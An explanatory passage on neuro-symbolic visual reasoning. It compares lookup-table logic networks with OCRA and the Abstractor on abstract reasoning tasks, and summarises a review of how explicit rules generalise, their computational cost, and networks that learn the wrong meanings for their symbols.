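*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) replaces the arithmetic of a relational bottleneck with small lookup tables. The system uses slot attention to separate the objects in an image, then turns each number in an object's code into a row of bits that show which thresholds the number exceeds. With thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, 0.6 becomes 1 1 0 and 0.9 becomes 1 1 1. Each table in the next layer compares one bit of the first object with the matching bit of the second. Two bits can form only four pairs, so a table that outputs 1 for 00 and 11, and 0 for 01 and 10, detects a match in any object, whether or not it appeared in training.

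Eren and colleagues tested their system on the four tasks that Webb and colleagues had used for the ESBN, again with only five of the 100 characters in training. The table shows the percentage accuracy of their system and of OCRA, the best earlier model in their comparison, which passes relations between objects to a transformer.

| Task | Lookup tables | OCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 98.6 | 88.0 |
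| Match-to-sample | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| Distribution of three | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| Identity rules | 91.5 | 92.8 |

With only two characters in training, the lookup tables scored 85.3% on the first task and OCRA scored 66.5%. Accuracy also depended on how the tables were wired. When Eren and colleagues connected the first layer's tables to random bits instead of matching bits, accuracy on match-to-sample fell from 88.5% to 60.1%.

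The advantage disappeared on matrix puzzles, where several rules can apply at once. After training on simple geometric shapes, the system scored 70.4% on three-rule puzzles with new shapes, while a model that combines slot attention with the Abstractor scored 78.3%. The system's lookup tables reduced the arithmetic for the reasoning stage by a factor of about 400. But the total saving was only about 2%, because reasoning took just 274 million operations in the Abstractor model, while separating the objects took about 13.6 billion in both.

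### Rules with the wrong meaning

Marra and colleagues, in a review written after a 2026 workshop, treat the idea that explicit rules improve out-of-distribution generalisation as a hypothesis with some encouraging support. Besides the Neural Logic Machines, they cite systems that learned to add numbers longer than those in training and to choose moves in Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more disks. In each case, the same rules apply to the small and large problems. Marra and colleagues say researchers still need to establish when such structure helps, and how far the benefit depends on the encoded knowledge remaining valid in the new setting.

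The amount of computation is another obstacle. A system that reasons exactly about 30 uncertain yes-or-no facts may have to consider over a billion combinations, and training can require this calculation many times. Approximations reduce the computation but may weaken the guarantees that made explicit rules attractive. Marra and colleagues reject the blanket claim that symbolic methods cannot scale, and point out that language models already rely on symbolic tools such as proof checkers.

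Even a correct rule can fail if the network attaches the wrong meanings to its symbols. Suppose a network has to label three images of digits and is trained only to make the first two labels add up to the third. It can do this by labelling every image 0. In another of the review's examples, a driving system learns to stop for red lights and pedestrians, but it represents pedestrians as red lights because both lead to the same action. The mistake has no effect until someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people.
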